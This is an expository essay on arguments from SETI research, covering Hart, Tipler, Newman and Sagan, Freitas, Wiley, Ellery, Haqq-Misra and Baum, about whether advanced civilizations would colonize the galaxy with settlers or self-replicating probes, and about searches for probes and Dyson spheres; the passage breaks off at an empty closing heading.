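# Arguments from SETI that advanced civilizations need not expand through the galaxy

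## The argument that expanding civilizations would have filled the galaxy

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find technological civilizations beyond Earth, and the field of research around that attempt. In a chapter for Zuckerman and Hart (1995), *Extraterrestrials*, the astronomer Jill Tarter explains that searchers look for technology because they can hope to detect it across interstellar distances, whereas they cannot detect intelligence directly. Most searchers have used radio telescopes. Others look for spacecraft in the solar system or for heat from very large structures around other stars.

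The Milky Way is a disc of roughly 250 billion stars, about 100,000 light years across. It is about 13 billion years old, while the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. A craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the disc in a million years. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* that such a craft could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They also cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable region are older than the Sun, so other civilizations, if there are any, may have had a very long head start. The apparent conflict between the time available for travel and the lack of any sign of visitors is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked "Where are they?" early in the atomic age.

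Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 published papers that turned Fermi's question into an argument that nobody else is there. Both papers depend on the premise that at least one civilization, given time, would spread through the galaxy. Several writers on SETI have disputed that premise.

### Hart's argument

Hart starts from an observation he calls Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Some may have visited, but none settled here. He concludes that no other civilizations exist, because any that did would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized the galaxy, as humans colonized the Earth. He sorts the rival explanations of Fact A into four classes (physical, sociological, temporal, and "they have already come") and tries to refute each.

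Physical explanations say that travel between the stars is infeasible. At a tenth of light speed the trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, takes 88 years. Hart replies that travelers might sleep through the voyage, or live much longer than humans do, or raise new generations on board, and that robots could go instead. For the energy he offers a calculation. A ship of mass M at a tenth of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007Fc², and he assumes that the engine turns a third of this into motion:

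0.005Mc² = 0.007Fc² / 3, so F = 2.14M.

Ship and fuel together then weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. Braking at the far end multiplies the mass by the same factor again, for a total of just under 10, or about nine tonnes of fuel per tonne of ship. This looks about right. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give a fusion rocket an exhaust speed of 0.084 of light speed, which yields a factor of 3.3 per burn under the standard rocket equation. Hart's argument about cosmic rays and weightlessness is weaker. He cites the success of the Apollo and Skylab missions, which lasted only days or months.

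Temporal explanations say that other civilizations have not had time to reach us. To test this, Hart estimates how long humans would take to spread through the galaxy if they set out now. They send ships to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and each colony later does the same. With no pause between voyages, the edge of the settled region moves as fast as the ships. It advances 65,000 light years in 650,000 years, which takes in most of the galaxy. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage lasts before launching its own ships, the time roughly doubles. Hart rounds this up to a "time-unit" of 2 million years. The galaxy, which he takes to be 10 billion years old, is therefore 5,000 units old.

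If every other civilization started too late to have reached us, the first species with the ability and the wish to travel took some 5,000 units to appear, and humanity, the second, came less than one unit later. Hart calls this a remarkable coincidence. If starting dates are spread evenly over the galaxy's history, the chance that a given rival started too late to be here is 1 in 5,000, and the chance that two independent rivals both did is 1 in 25 million. An even spread probably favors Hart's argument too much, because planets and heavy elements had to form first. Counting only the last 5 billion years raises the first figure to 1 in 2,500, which hardly helps his critics.

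Most rival explanations are sociological. They hold that other civilizations could come to Earth but don't, perhaps because they prefer spiritual contemplation, destroy themselves in nuclear wars, or keep the Earth as a kind of wildlife preserve (the "zoo hypothesis"). Hart thinks these explanations share a weakness. Each works only if it holds for every civilization, at every stage of its history after it becomes able to travel. If the inhabitants of a planet of Vega cared only for contemplation in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they stayed away then, but their descendants a thousand years later, or any later generation, might feel differently. Even if the Vegans never changed, their habits would not explain why civilizations at Procyon, Sirius or Altair stayed away. Later writers call this objection non-exclusiveness, a name that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*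 (2026) credits to David Brin.

Suppose 10,000 civilizations have arisen and each independently either expands or stays home. For even odds that none expands, each must have less than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of expanding, so a tendency that keeps 90 percent of civilizations at home is far too weak. With only ten civilizations, the same tendency leaves a 35 percent chance that none expands, which makes it a reasonable explanation of Fact A. These calculations no longer apply if a common cause holds back every civilization, such as a limit to growth that all of them run into. A reply to Hart therefore needs either few civilizations or a cause that holds all of them back.

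He also objects that nobody has proposed a test of the zoo hypothesis or its relatives, and that the only technological species available for study has colonized every part of the globe it could. However, a correspondent wrote in *Physics Today* in 1982 that people are no better placed to theorize about extraterrestrial societies than Aristotle was to theorize about physics. This criticism also applies to the theory that some extraterrestrial society would expand, though that theory assumes less, since it requires only one to do so.

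The remaining possibility is that visitors have already come. If they first came within the last 5,000 years, this requires an even closer coincidence, since 5,000 years is 1/400 of a time-unit. If they came 50 million years ago, one needs a sociological explanation for why nobody arrived later and stayed. Hart treats the claim that they are here now, in UFOs, as a denial of Fact A and sets it aside because very few astronomers believe it. He concludes that humanity is probably the first civilization in the galaxy and that an extensive radio search is probably a waste of money. NASA began such a search in 1992, but Congress soon ended it.

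### Tipler's self-copying probes

Tipler, then in the mathematics department at Berkeley, replaced the settlers in the argument with machines. His 1980 paper also appeared in Catalan, as Tipler (1981), *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* ("Intelligent extraterrestrial beings do not exist"). It relies on the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination and sends them on to further stars. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a self-reproducing machine is possible in theory. In a passage quoted in Inverse's *Von Neumann Probes*, Tipler describes the machine he wanted, a "universal constructor" that could build anything, including itself, given raw materials and instructions. He was not the first to think of sending one to the stars. Robert Freitas had carried out an engineering analysis of such a probe in 1979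 and 1980, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Freitas co-wrote.

The probe's payload is the constructor, which Tipler supposes to be about as intelligent as a human. The probe also carries a means of braking at the target star and a smaller drive, perhaps a solar sail, for moving around the system. On arrival it looks for asteroids, comets and similar debris, which almost any star system should have, even one without planets. It uses this material to copy itself and its rocket engines, and launches the copies at the nearest stars. Then it explores the system and radios home what it finds. It could also build a habitat and, if given the genetic information, grow members of its makers' species to settle the system.

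Tipler argues that other species would build such a thing by borrowing an assumption SETI already relies on, that human development is typical. Without this assumption, there is no reason to expect other species to use radio at all. If it holds, a species capable of interstellar radio must also have rockets at least as good as ours, since humans began developing rockets some 600 years before they suspected that radio waves existed. It must also have advanced computers, or soon will. Tipler thought that computing, not rocketry, kept humans from starting at once, and he cited experts who expected the necessary machine within a century.

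Tipler makes a similar case about motives. A species that wants to talk by radio has to guess the right frequency and may wait millions of years for an answer. A probe would find its neighbors even if they had no radio, and it would send back information about a star system even if nobody lived there. Settling other stars would also protect a species against the death of its own star or a nuclear war. Some species might fear losing control of the machines, a worry that Tipler answers briefly and that Carl Sagan and William Newman made central to their reply. Tipler shows that any radio-using species would have reasons to build a probe, but not that it would act on them. Non-exclusiveness, the argument that only one species needs to expand, answers this objection if there are many such species, but is much weaker if there are two or three.

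Tipler's cost estimate is low because the home species pays only for slow probes launched on chemical rockets. Each probe carries plans for faster ones, which it builds and fuels at its first stop. Launching a nuclear rocket of a kind engineers had already studied would cost about 3 trillion dollars at 1979 prices, roughly the gross national product of the United States, and nearly all of that would go on fuel. The chemical rocket instead uses Jupiter's gravity to fall close to the Sun, fires its engine there, and leaves the solar system at about 90 kilometers a second, or 0.0003 of light speed. Tipler prices a slow probe at under a billion dollars and sends three in case of failure, for a total of about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program. This total leaves out the cost of inventing the constructor, which is surely the largest expense. Tipler expects a species to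 develop the constructor for other purposes anyway, which may be true.

His timescales follow from a simple formula. If stars lie a distance d apart, probes fly at speed v, and a probe needs a time t to copy itself and its rocket, then the front advances at

d / (d/v + t).

Tipler takes d, the distance covered in each step, as 5 light years. At 0.05 of light speed, each step takes 100 years of flight and another 100 to build a copy, so the front moves 0.025 light years a year and crosses the galaxy in 4 million years. At 0.0003 of light speed, each flight takes nearly 17,000 years, so the copying time hardly matters, and the crossing takes about 300 million years. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright for an even slower front, moving at about the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, which would reach every star within 2 billion years.

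All of these times are shorter than the age of the galaxy, as Tipler's argument requires, but they support Hart's argument from coincidence to different degrees. The last column below shows each crossing time divided by 10 billion years, again assuming evenly spread starting dates.

| Case | Time to cross | Chance that a given rival started too late |
|---|---|---|
| Hart, no pauses | 650,000 years | 1 in 15,000 |
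| Hart, with pauses | 1.3 million years | 1 in 7,700 |
| Tipler, fast probes | 4 million years | 1 in 2,500 |
| Tipler, slow probes | 300 million years | 1 in 33 |
| Wright, Voyager speeds | 2 billion years | 1 in 5 |

A 1 in 5 chance is not a remarkable coincidence. The combined odds still shrink quickly if there are many rival civilizations, but if there are only a handful, the strength of the argument depends on how fast the expansion front moves. Newman and Sagan's models give crossing times from 50 million to a billion years, which puts them in the lower half of the table.

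Tipler also used the absence of probes to estimate how rare probe-building civilizations must be. He estimated that about 100 billion stars are old enough for probes from them to have reached us by now. Since none have arrived, the chance that a given star produces them is at most about 1 in 100 billion. If a tenth of stars have a habitable planet, the chance that such a planet develops life, intelligence and interstellar communication is at most about 1 in 10 billion.

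Armstrong and Sandberg strengthened the argument by extending it to other galaxies. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. They also find that civilizations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light. An explanation for why none has arrived must therefore cover those galaxies as well as our own. The calculation is sensitive to intergalactic dust, and they say that ten times as many large grains would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies.

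### From "not observed" to "not here"

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still treated the absence of visitors as an "undeniable fact", but he stated it as the claim that such beings are "not obviously present" on Earth or in the solar system. The word "obviously" is important because it makes this claim weaker than saying they are absent. Freitas (1983) had argued in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* that nobody was entitled to the stronger claim, because nobody had looked.

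His typical probe is 1 to 10 meters across, large enough to carry an antenna and to survive small impacts for millions of years. The solar system out to Pluto's orbit has a volume of about 260,000 cubic astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). At best, telescopes of the time could have picked out a ten-meter object in the nearest 4 of these, and only if it was shiny, still and turned the right way. That leaves about 99.999 percent of the space unexamined. He puts the total area of surfaces other than the Earth's at 100 billion square kilometers. People had seen less than 50 million of these in enough detail, which left 99.95 percent unexplored.

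The figure for surface area is too high because it includes Jupiter and Saturn, which account for about 100 billion square kilometers but have no ground for a probe to stand on. The rocky planets and large moons total roughly a billion square kilometers. About 95 percent of that area is unexamined, which is still easily enough to support Freitas's conclusion.

Tipler conceded that an advanced species could hide in the solar system if it wished. But he thought that visitors would probably have come long ago, when the Earth had only single-celled life and they had no reason to hide, and that the asteroid belt would now be full of their debris. Freitas replies that the debris would be tiny. In his design, a probe with its fuel weighs perhaps 10 million tonnes, so ten copies would use up 100 million tonnes, or one asteroid 400 meters wide, and nobody would notice that it was gone.

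This weakens Tipler's argument more than Hart's. Fact A concerns beings who come to Earth and stay, and a settled Earth would be hard to overlook. Freitas accepts that the intact planets rule out any nearby civilization that consumes whole star systems. To explain why every visitor was quiet, he suggests that greedy civilizations may destroy themselves before they get far, which is the kind of sociological explanation Hart rejected. Freitas does establish that Tipler's limit of 1 in 100 billion applies only to conspicuous probes.

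### What searches had covered by 2026

There have been few searches for artifacts. In the early 1980s, Freitas and Francisco Valdes used optical telescopes to look for objects near the Earth, including at the points where a probe could keep its place relative to the Earth and the Moon, and found none. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) reports a trial of a cheaper method, which looks for glints of sunlight inside the Earth's shadow. Ordinary satellites go dark there, so a flash should come from something farther out. Researchers have also trained AI models to recognize human-made debris in Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter images of the Moon, and Centauri Dreams suggests that such models might detect an alien probe too. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) proposes sifting a cubic meter of lunar soil for microscopic grains of technological debris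 from other star systems.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) repeats that it is no surprise we have not yet found objects of 1 to 10 meters. Vidal and colleagues also cite work suggesting that erosion and the movement of the crust would probably erase the traces of any civilization on Earth older than about 4 million years, which is less than a thousandth of the planet's history. They say it is a mistake to conclude that there are no civilizations because we know of no probes, since there has been so little searching. That seems right for small probes and ancient visits.

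Astronomers can look for large structures from afar. A civilization that surrounds its star with energy collectors, called a Dyson sphere, must give off the energy as waste heat, which would show up as extra infrared light. Dust around a star also produces extra infrared light. The IRAS satellite found such an excess around many nearby stars in 1983, and follow-up work traced it to small orbiting particles.

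The most extensive recent search, Project Hephaistos, examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (nearly 1,000 light years). In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three similar ones and found nothing unusual about the stars themselves.

For several of the candidates, the extra infrared light comes from something behind the star. The infrared data came from the WISE satellite, which blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of the seven and found a dusty galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each. At a wavelength of 15 micrometers, the stars contribute only about 2 and 10 percent of the light. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential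 Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found significant contamination in two more, and earlier radio observations had traced a fifth to an active galaxy. Two of the original seven and the three additions remain unsettled. Four of these five show at least marginal signs of contamination. The other looks clean in the archival tests, but this is weak evidence because one of the Webb targets had also passed them.

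The search covered five million stars, about 0.002 percent of the galaxy's total. This local sample can still test whether a civilization has filled the galaxy, because such a civilization would also live around nearby stars. The search had no confirmed Dyson sphere by mid-2026, which counts against a galaxy in which most stars have nearly complete spheres. It is much weaker evidence against partial spheres. Zackrisson and colleagues note that the project's earlier limits on these were weak because dusty young stars look so similar. The search would not have detected settlers who used only a small part of their star's light.

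## Population models and the case against self-copying probes

Hart assumed that the edge of a settled region moves about as fast as its ships. Newman and Sagan called this a "fatal confusion" in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), a Cornell report that led to a 1981 paper in *Icarus*. They argued that the speed of settlement depends mainly on how long a new colony needs before it can found colonies of its own. In their historical example, the Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, the Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the planets. Each colony took centuries or more to gather the resources for the next step, while its founders declined.

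### The speed of a settlement front

Newman and Sagan borrowed their mathematics from biology, where a similar equation describes how muskrats spread through central Europe after 1905. Each animal wanders in a random direction before it breeds, and the population spreads out much as a gas does. To adapt the model to people, Newman and Sagan made settlers leave more readily when a world is crowded and had each world's population stop growing at a fixed limit.

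In this model, net migration occurs only when neighboring worlds differ in population density. Deep inside the settled region every world is full, so settlers set out only from the frontier. Newman and Sagan also argue on economic grounds that the old central worlds would use nearly all their resources for their own upkeep, while the frontier has spare materials and shorter distances to cover.

When they solved the equations by computer, the population formed a wave of constant shape, moving at roughly

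speed = √(D × g).

Here g is the population growth rate, and D measures how readily people emigrate. D equals e × d² / 6, where e is the fraction of the population that leaves each year and d is the distance between habitable worlds. The speed of the ships does not appear in the formula, and Newman and Sagan remark that even faster-than-light travel would change little.

In their standard case, g is 0.0001 a year, a sixth of the human rate in the centuries before 1750, and e is one hundred-millionth, roughly the rate if Earth launched one ship of 10,000 people every century. Habitable worlds lie about 3 parsecs (10 light years) apart. The front then moves 1.3 millionths of a parsec a year, or about a kilometer a second, slower than the Voyager spacecraft. At this speed it would take about 15 billion years to cross 65,000 light years, longer than the galaxy has existed.

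Newman and Sagan also calculate how long the nearest civilization must last for its settlers to have reached the Earth, assuming that one new civilization arises in the galaxy every ten years. The longer civilizations last, the more of them exist at once, and the closer the nearest one is. On the standard figures, it would be about 42 parsecs away and would have to last 33 million years. With zero population growth, where births and deaths balance, the required lifetime rises to 13 billion years. Because the total population stays fixed, people thin out as they spread and have less and less reason to move on. Each doubling of the distance takes 256 times as long. They conclude that nobody has settled the Earth because there are too many worlds to settle in the time a civilization is likely to last.

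### Why Jones found faster fronts

Eric Jones of Los Alamos had reached the opposite result with Monte Carlo simulations, which decide chance events by random draws. According to Newman and Sagan, the settlement front in his simulations rarely moved slower than a tenth of the ships' speed, so ships traveling at a tenth of light speed would fill the galaxy in about 10 million years. His *Estimates of expansion time scales* concludes that only extreme assumptions about growth, emigration or the range of ships could slow or halt an expansion. In a letter in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, Jones and Barham Smith put the time at no more than 100 million years.

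Newman and Sagan traced the difference to who sends settlers. In Jones's simulations every full world sends them, so the number of settlers grows exponentially and the front keeps accelerating. A rough count from world to world suggests that who sends them matters less than the rates.

If a full frontier world has 10 billion people, 100 of them leave each year at the standard rate. Split evenly among six neighboring planets, they supply each with about 17 settlers a year. The population on each new planet also grows by 0.01 percent a year, so the planet fills in about 110,000 years. Crossing 65,000 light years takes about 6,300 such steps, or about 700 million years. The table compares this calculation with Newman and Sagan's formula for their standard case and for two sets of higher rates.

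| Growth a year | Emigrants a year | Crossing time by the formula | Crossing time from world to world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 15 billion years | 700 million years |
| 0.01% | 3 in 10,000 | 90 million years | 70 million years |
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1.5 billion years | 10 million years |

Newman and Sagan's estimate for the European colonization of North America in the eighteenth century was three in 10,000, and the human population was growing at roughly 1 percent when they wrote. Even if only frontier worlds send settlers, as this calculation assumes, either change shortens the crossing time to the range Jones found.

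The two methods disagree most in the standard case because the formula treats settled space as a continuous medium, which works when the front is thick compared with the gaps between worlds. In the standard case, the front's thickness, √(D/g), is 0.013 parsecs, while the gaps are 3 parsecs. So the 15-billion-year figure seems to come mostly from the approximation. Counting from world to world also lowers the 33-million-year threshold to about 3 million years. The range of 50 million to a billion years given earlier for Newman and Sagan's models fits this count better than it fits their own standard case.

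Newman and Sagan defend a growth rate of 0.01 percent a year with an argument by the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, that even expansion at the speed of light cannot keep pace with exponential growth for long. This means that a civilization must stop growing once it has run out of room, but settlers on an empty planet could grow by 1 percent a year for well over a thousand years before they met any limit. Newman and Sagan also point out that people who live for generations on a slow ship have to keep their numbers constant. For this to justify the low rate, their descendants would have to keep up the habit for a very long time after landing. David Brin complained in *Xenology* that Newman and Sagan were making excuses for extraterrestrials.

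Newman and Sagan accept that civilizations lasting billions of years could have settled the Earth from much farther away, but they doubt that such old civilizations would want to. If people had conquered aging, for example, they might avoid anything as dangerous as interstellar travel. This sociological explanation is open to Hart's objection that it must hold for every civilization. Younger civilizations may die before their settlers get here, but their colonies could keep expanding without them. In Newman and Sagan's own example, Phoenicia declined and its successors went on to explore the solar system.

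Expansion could also be patchier. *Computer simulation of cultural drift*, from 1984, models societies whose cultures change at random in matters of little practical value. The simulated civilizations are irregular in shape, expand more slowly, and leave habitable worlds unsettled close to home. Such gaps might explain why one civilization missed the Earth, but they hardly explain why many did.

### Sagan and Newman's reply to Tipler

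Slow population growth does not answer Tipler's argument, because his probes need only decades or centuries to copy themselves. Sagan and Newman answered him separately in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence", published in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society* in 1983. The account of that paper's argument here is based on Centauri Dreams and Wiley (2011), *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*.

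The title likens Tipler's conclusion about humanity to solipsism, the doctrine that only one's own mind is certain to exist. N. L. Cohen, who had carried out a SETI search, had made a similar joke in Physics Today. Cohen asked how we know that Frank Tipler exists, since few of the 4 billion people on Earth had ever seen him, and suggested that perhaps somebody should methodically search New Orleans.

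Newman and Sagan disagreed with Tipler about what absence of evidence can show. In their 1978 report, Newman and Sagan wrote that astronomers might not have looked in the right place, with the right instruments, at the right time. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a petition with 68 other signatories, including Newman and Jones, Sagan (1982) maintained that only observation could settle whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists. Tipler replied in a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books that the absence of extraterrestrials from the solar system is itself a fact about them.

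Failure to find a probe is strong evidence against one only if people were likely to notice it. If someone gives even odds that a small, silent probe lies somewhere in the solar system, and searches so far had a 5 percent chance of finding it, then finding nothing lowers the probability only from 50 to about 49 percent. People could hardly have missed a probe that takes planets apart, so finding no sign of one would be close to proof that none is here.

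Sagan and Newman's main argument is that self-copying probes, if they existed, would by now have begun to consume a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials. Tipler gave his probe a payload of about 1,000 tonnes. By a rough calculation, if such machines kept doubling in number, their mass would equal that of all the stars in the galaxy after about 117 doublings. If they could use only planets, which make up about a thousandth of our solar system's mass, they would run out of material only ten doublings sooner.

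Travel time would slow this growth long before the last doubling. The 443-ton seed factory in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* doubles every 54 years, so 117 doublings would take 6,300 years. A probe moving at a tenth of light speed covers only 630 light years in that time. The copies would run out of local material and have to wait until probes reached new systems, so the process would take as long as the probes need to cross the galaxy. By Tipler's figures for fast probes, that is still only a few million years.

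A survey that stops once each of 250 billion stars has a probe takes only 38 doublings, and all the probes' payloads together would weigh about as much as one asteroid 60 kilometers across. According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did. The catastrophe they describe would require probes that keep copying themselves long after the survey is complete.

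### Whether every civilization would refrain

Sagan and Newman thought that sooner or later some self-copying probes would ignore their limits. As Wiley summarizes the argument, a copying error might produce such a probe, and its descendants might wipe out their makers or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes, so a wise civilization would never build one. Tipler's 1986 letter adds that Sagan expected advanced civilizations to stop intelligent machines from expanding through the galaxy. Michael Arbib had already asked what would happen if the probes mutated when he proposed them in 1974. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in Physics Today that cosmic rays would steadily alter the probes, and guessed that a careful society would keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs of home.

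Sagan and Newman thus agree with Tipler that nobody has ever released an unrestrained probe. If there have been many civilizations, each must have refrained or been stopped. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nuclear weapons also threaten their makers, yet humans built tens of thousands. Natural selection among civilizations would not explain the absence of probes either. Unlike a nuclear war, which leaves a dead civilization silent, the probes would outlast a civilization they destroyed. Other civilizations might hunt them down, but they would need to be near every place where someone could build a probe. Newman and Sagan's slow fronts make such wide coverage unlikely.

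Wiley estimates how many probes there should be. He multiplies four quantities:

- the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies separately (100,000 to 10 billion)
- the share of them that send probes (at least a tenth)
- the number of missions each one sends (1 to 10)
- the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches (at least a hundredth).

The result is between 100 and 100 billion probes in the solar system now. Anyone who thinks civilizations are rare will reject the first figure. But if there have been 100,000 societies and a single mission can cover the galaxy, fewer than 1 in 100,000 can have sent one, so almost every society would have to have been prudent enough not to.

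Other critics thought the expense would deter civilizations. The radio astronomer Frank Drake argued in Physics Today that anyone who paid for a probe would want results within about a century, so it would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light. He estimated that this would take 10²² joules, as much energy as the United States produces in 100 years. Tipler replied that a rocket driven by thermonuclear explosions would not draw on a planet's power stations. He allowed that such a probe, with fuel for braking, would cost about 100 trillion dollars at current prices. But raw materials had been getting cheaper relative to wages for two centuries, and if that continued, the cost would fall to 100 billion dollars in another 400 years. His slow probes were already much cheaper. Michael Gerver doubted that any species would pay even for those, since they would report nothing for 10,000 years.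 Tipler's argument about cost is stronger than Drake's, but it does not address Gerver's objection to the long wait.

### Limits on copying

According to Wiley, Tipler foresaw the danger of runaway copying and pointed out in his original paper that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from working at all. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number that reveals whether copied data have changed, might be enough. He also compares the roughly 100 billion copyings needed to survey the galaxy with the 10,000 trillion or so cell divisions in a human lifetime, and notes that many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a runaway is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, before counting any advantage of good engineering.

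This is reassuring about a single mission, but Wiley's figures imply between 10,000 and 100 billion missions over the history of the galaxy. If each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of runaways would be between 0.1 and 1,000,000. To keep the higher figure below one, engineers would have to do a million times better than biology. Wiley expects an improvement of many orders of magnitude, and he is probably right about copying data. Such an improvement is less clear for a machine exposed to cosmic rays for millions of years, or for an intelligent one that changes its own aims.

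Wiley thinks intelligence would make the probes safer, since a machine at least as clever as a human should recognize a harmful copy. If we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans devouring the galaxy, he argues, we shouldn't expect it of probes. Tipler, in his letter to The New York Review of Books, argued instead that an intelligent machine is a person, so nobody may restrict its reproduction. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier proposal to design restrictions into the probes. Even if he is right about the ethics, other civilizations might disagree.

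Chyba and Hand suggested in 2005 that some mutant probes would start to prey on the others and so halt the expansion. Wiley replies that the predators would start behind and would also have to stop to copy themselves, so they could hardly catch prey that flies outward at full speed.

Whether anyone can build these machines is a separate question. Jonathan Katz wrote in Physics Today in 1982 that there was no evidence that humans would ever make a machine that turns rocks into rockets. Alex Ellery, a space engineer, has since worked on how to build one. In *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial for a journal issue on the subject, he recalls that he was a "staunch Saganite" until he read Tipler. He proposes to 3D-print robots from asteroid material, with electric motors and vacuum tubes as the key components. Like Tipler, he treats human development as typical, so he expects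 any other civilization to have such machines too. *Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 2019 conference abstract, makes the same argument and calls the counter-arguments weak. But humans have not yet built a machine that copies itself completely from raw rock, so it's early to assume that every civilization builds one.

To prevent runaway copying, Ellery proposes a safeguard based on the Hayflick limit, the maximum number of times that most human cells can divide. Each probe would carry a counter modeled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten with every division. When the counter ran out, the probe's memory would degrade, and a built-in virus would help to disable its copying. In his scheme, settlement of the galaxy takes 24 generations and about a million years, and no probe makes more than 48 copies. These numbers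 are consistent if each probe builds two copies per generation, because the population would then triple each time and reach about 280 billion after 24 generations, roughly one probe per star. A working counter would therefore stop the process long before the probes used up much of the galaxy. But cancer cells sometimes get around the Hayflick limit, and Ellery says that probes would need several more layers of protection that nobody has yet explored.

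If such limits on copying work, prudent civilizations lose their main reason not to build probes, which supports Tipler's argument. But the probes become much harder to notice. Ellery's design recycles nearly everything, and he expects its clearest trace to be large deposits of clay on asteroids. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler assumes that expansion never stops once it begins, and a working limit on copying would make that false.

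## The analogy with human societies that outgrow their resources

Newman and Sagan based their low growth rates on von Hoerner's point that no civilization can grow exponentially for long. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum later used the same point in a different reply to Hart. They argue from the history of human societies, some of which have grown slowly or collapsed.

### Von Hoerner's limit on growth

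Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, asked whether emigration to other stars could relieve an overcrowded planet. Suppose a population grows at a rate g and spreads through a sphere of radius r without becoming more crowded. The volume of the sphere must then also grow at the rate g. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the edge has to move outward at

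speed = g × r / 3.

The edge of the sphere must move faster as the sphere grows. At 2 percent a year, the human growth rate when von Hoerner wrote, the edge reaches the speed of light at a radius of 150 light years. Growth must then slow, however good the ships are. Von Hoerner credits the idea to a remark by Frank Drake.

He estimated that the sphere would contain 500,000 stars and 30,000 habitable planets, which the population would fill in about 500 years. He seems to have mistaken the sphere's volume in cubic parsecs for the number of stars. At the density he gives, the sphere would contain about 31,000 stars and 1,900 habitable planets, which would fill in about 380 years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, repeated the calculation with more recent growth rates of about 1 percent. They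 put the limit at 70 to 100 parsecs (230 to 330 light years), reached after 800 to 1,400 years.

This limits the growth rate, but the edge of settled space can keep moving outward at a steady speed while that rate falls. With Hart's ships, which travel at a tenth of the speed of light, growth of 2 percent a year reaches the limit when settled space has a radius of only 15 light years. Settled space in his account therefore grows more slowly than 2 percent a year almost from the start, yet his settlers still fill the galaxy within 2 million years.

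### From human societies to the galaxy

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, propose that we see no one because "exponential or other faster-growth is not a sustainable development pattern for intelligent civilizations". Hart had assumed that other civilizations would colonize the galaxy as humans colonized the Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept the comparison but argue that human populations that expand exponentially often, and perhaps always, do so in a way that eventually ends the expansion. The Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so consumption cannot grow forever.

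Some populations never expand like this. Haqq-Misra and Baum give the example of the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, who are as intelligent as anyone else. World population growth is also slowing. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite a projected peak of about 9 billion people around 2075, and the United Nations' 2024 projections put it at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Von Hoerner had extrapolated the trend of the previous 2,000 years to an infinite population in 2026. Growth has since slowed a great deal without a global collapse.

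Their main example of a collapse is Easter Island. Citing Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse*, they say that resource depletion probably caused or contributed to a major fall in population there. But Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, who published the genomes of 15 past islanders in *Nature* in 2024, found no sign of a crash in the 1600s, when the collapse supposedly happened. The population seems to have grown until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and epidemics devastated it. Even if Diamond was right, a collapse on one island did not undo the Polynesian settlement of the Pacific, which is a closer parallel to a galaxy of separate colonies.

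From these cases Haqq-Misra and Baum derive two kinds of civilization that Hart's argument cannot rule out:

- Slow-growing civilizations may be able to travel between stars but have not had time to reach the Earth. Some may have grown fast at first and then slowed down.
- Fast-growing civilizations may have collapsed on their home planet, within their solar system, or after filling the whole galaxy. They may have left ruins or a few survivors.

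Hart concluded that there are no other civilizations. Haqq-Misra and Baum think the evidence supports, at most, the narrower conclusion that no fast-growing civilization has lasted. They add that even this is not strictly proved, since such a civilization might exist without our having observed it.

They also mention a civilization that expands quickly, fills the galaxy, and then learns to live within its means. They say the absence of a galactic civilization suggests that this hasn't happened. But that absence is what a reply to Hart has to explain, and human history makes this course look quite natural, since people settled nearly all of the Earth first and their numbers are leveling off only now.

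### How little growth Hart's argument needs

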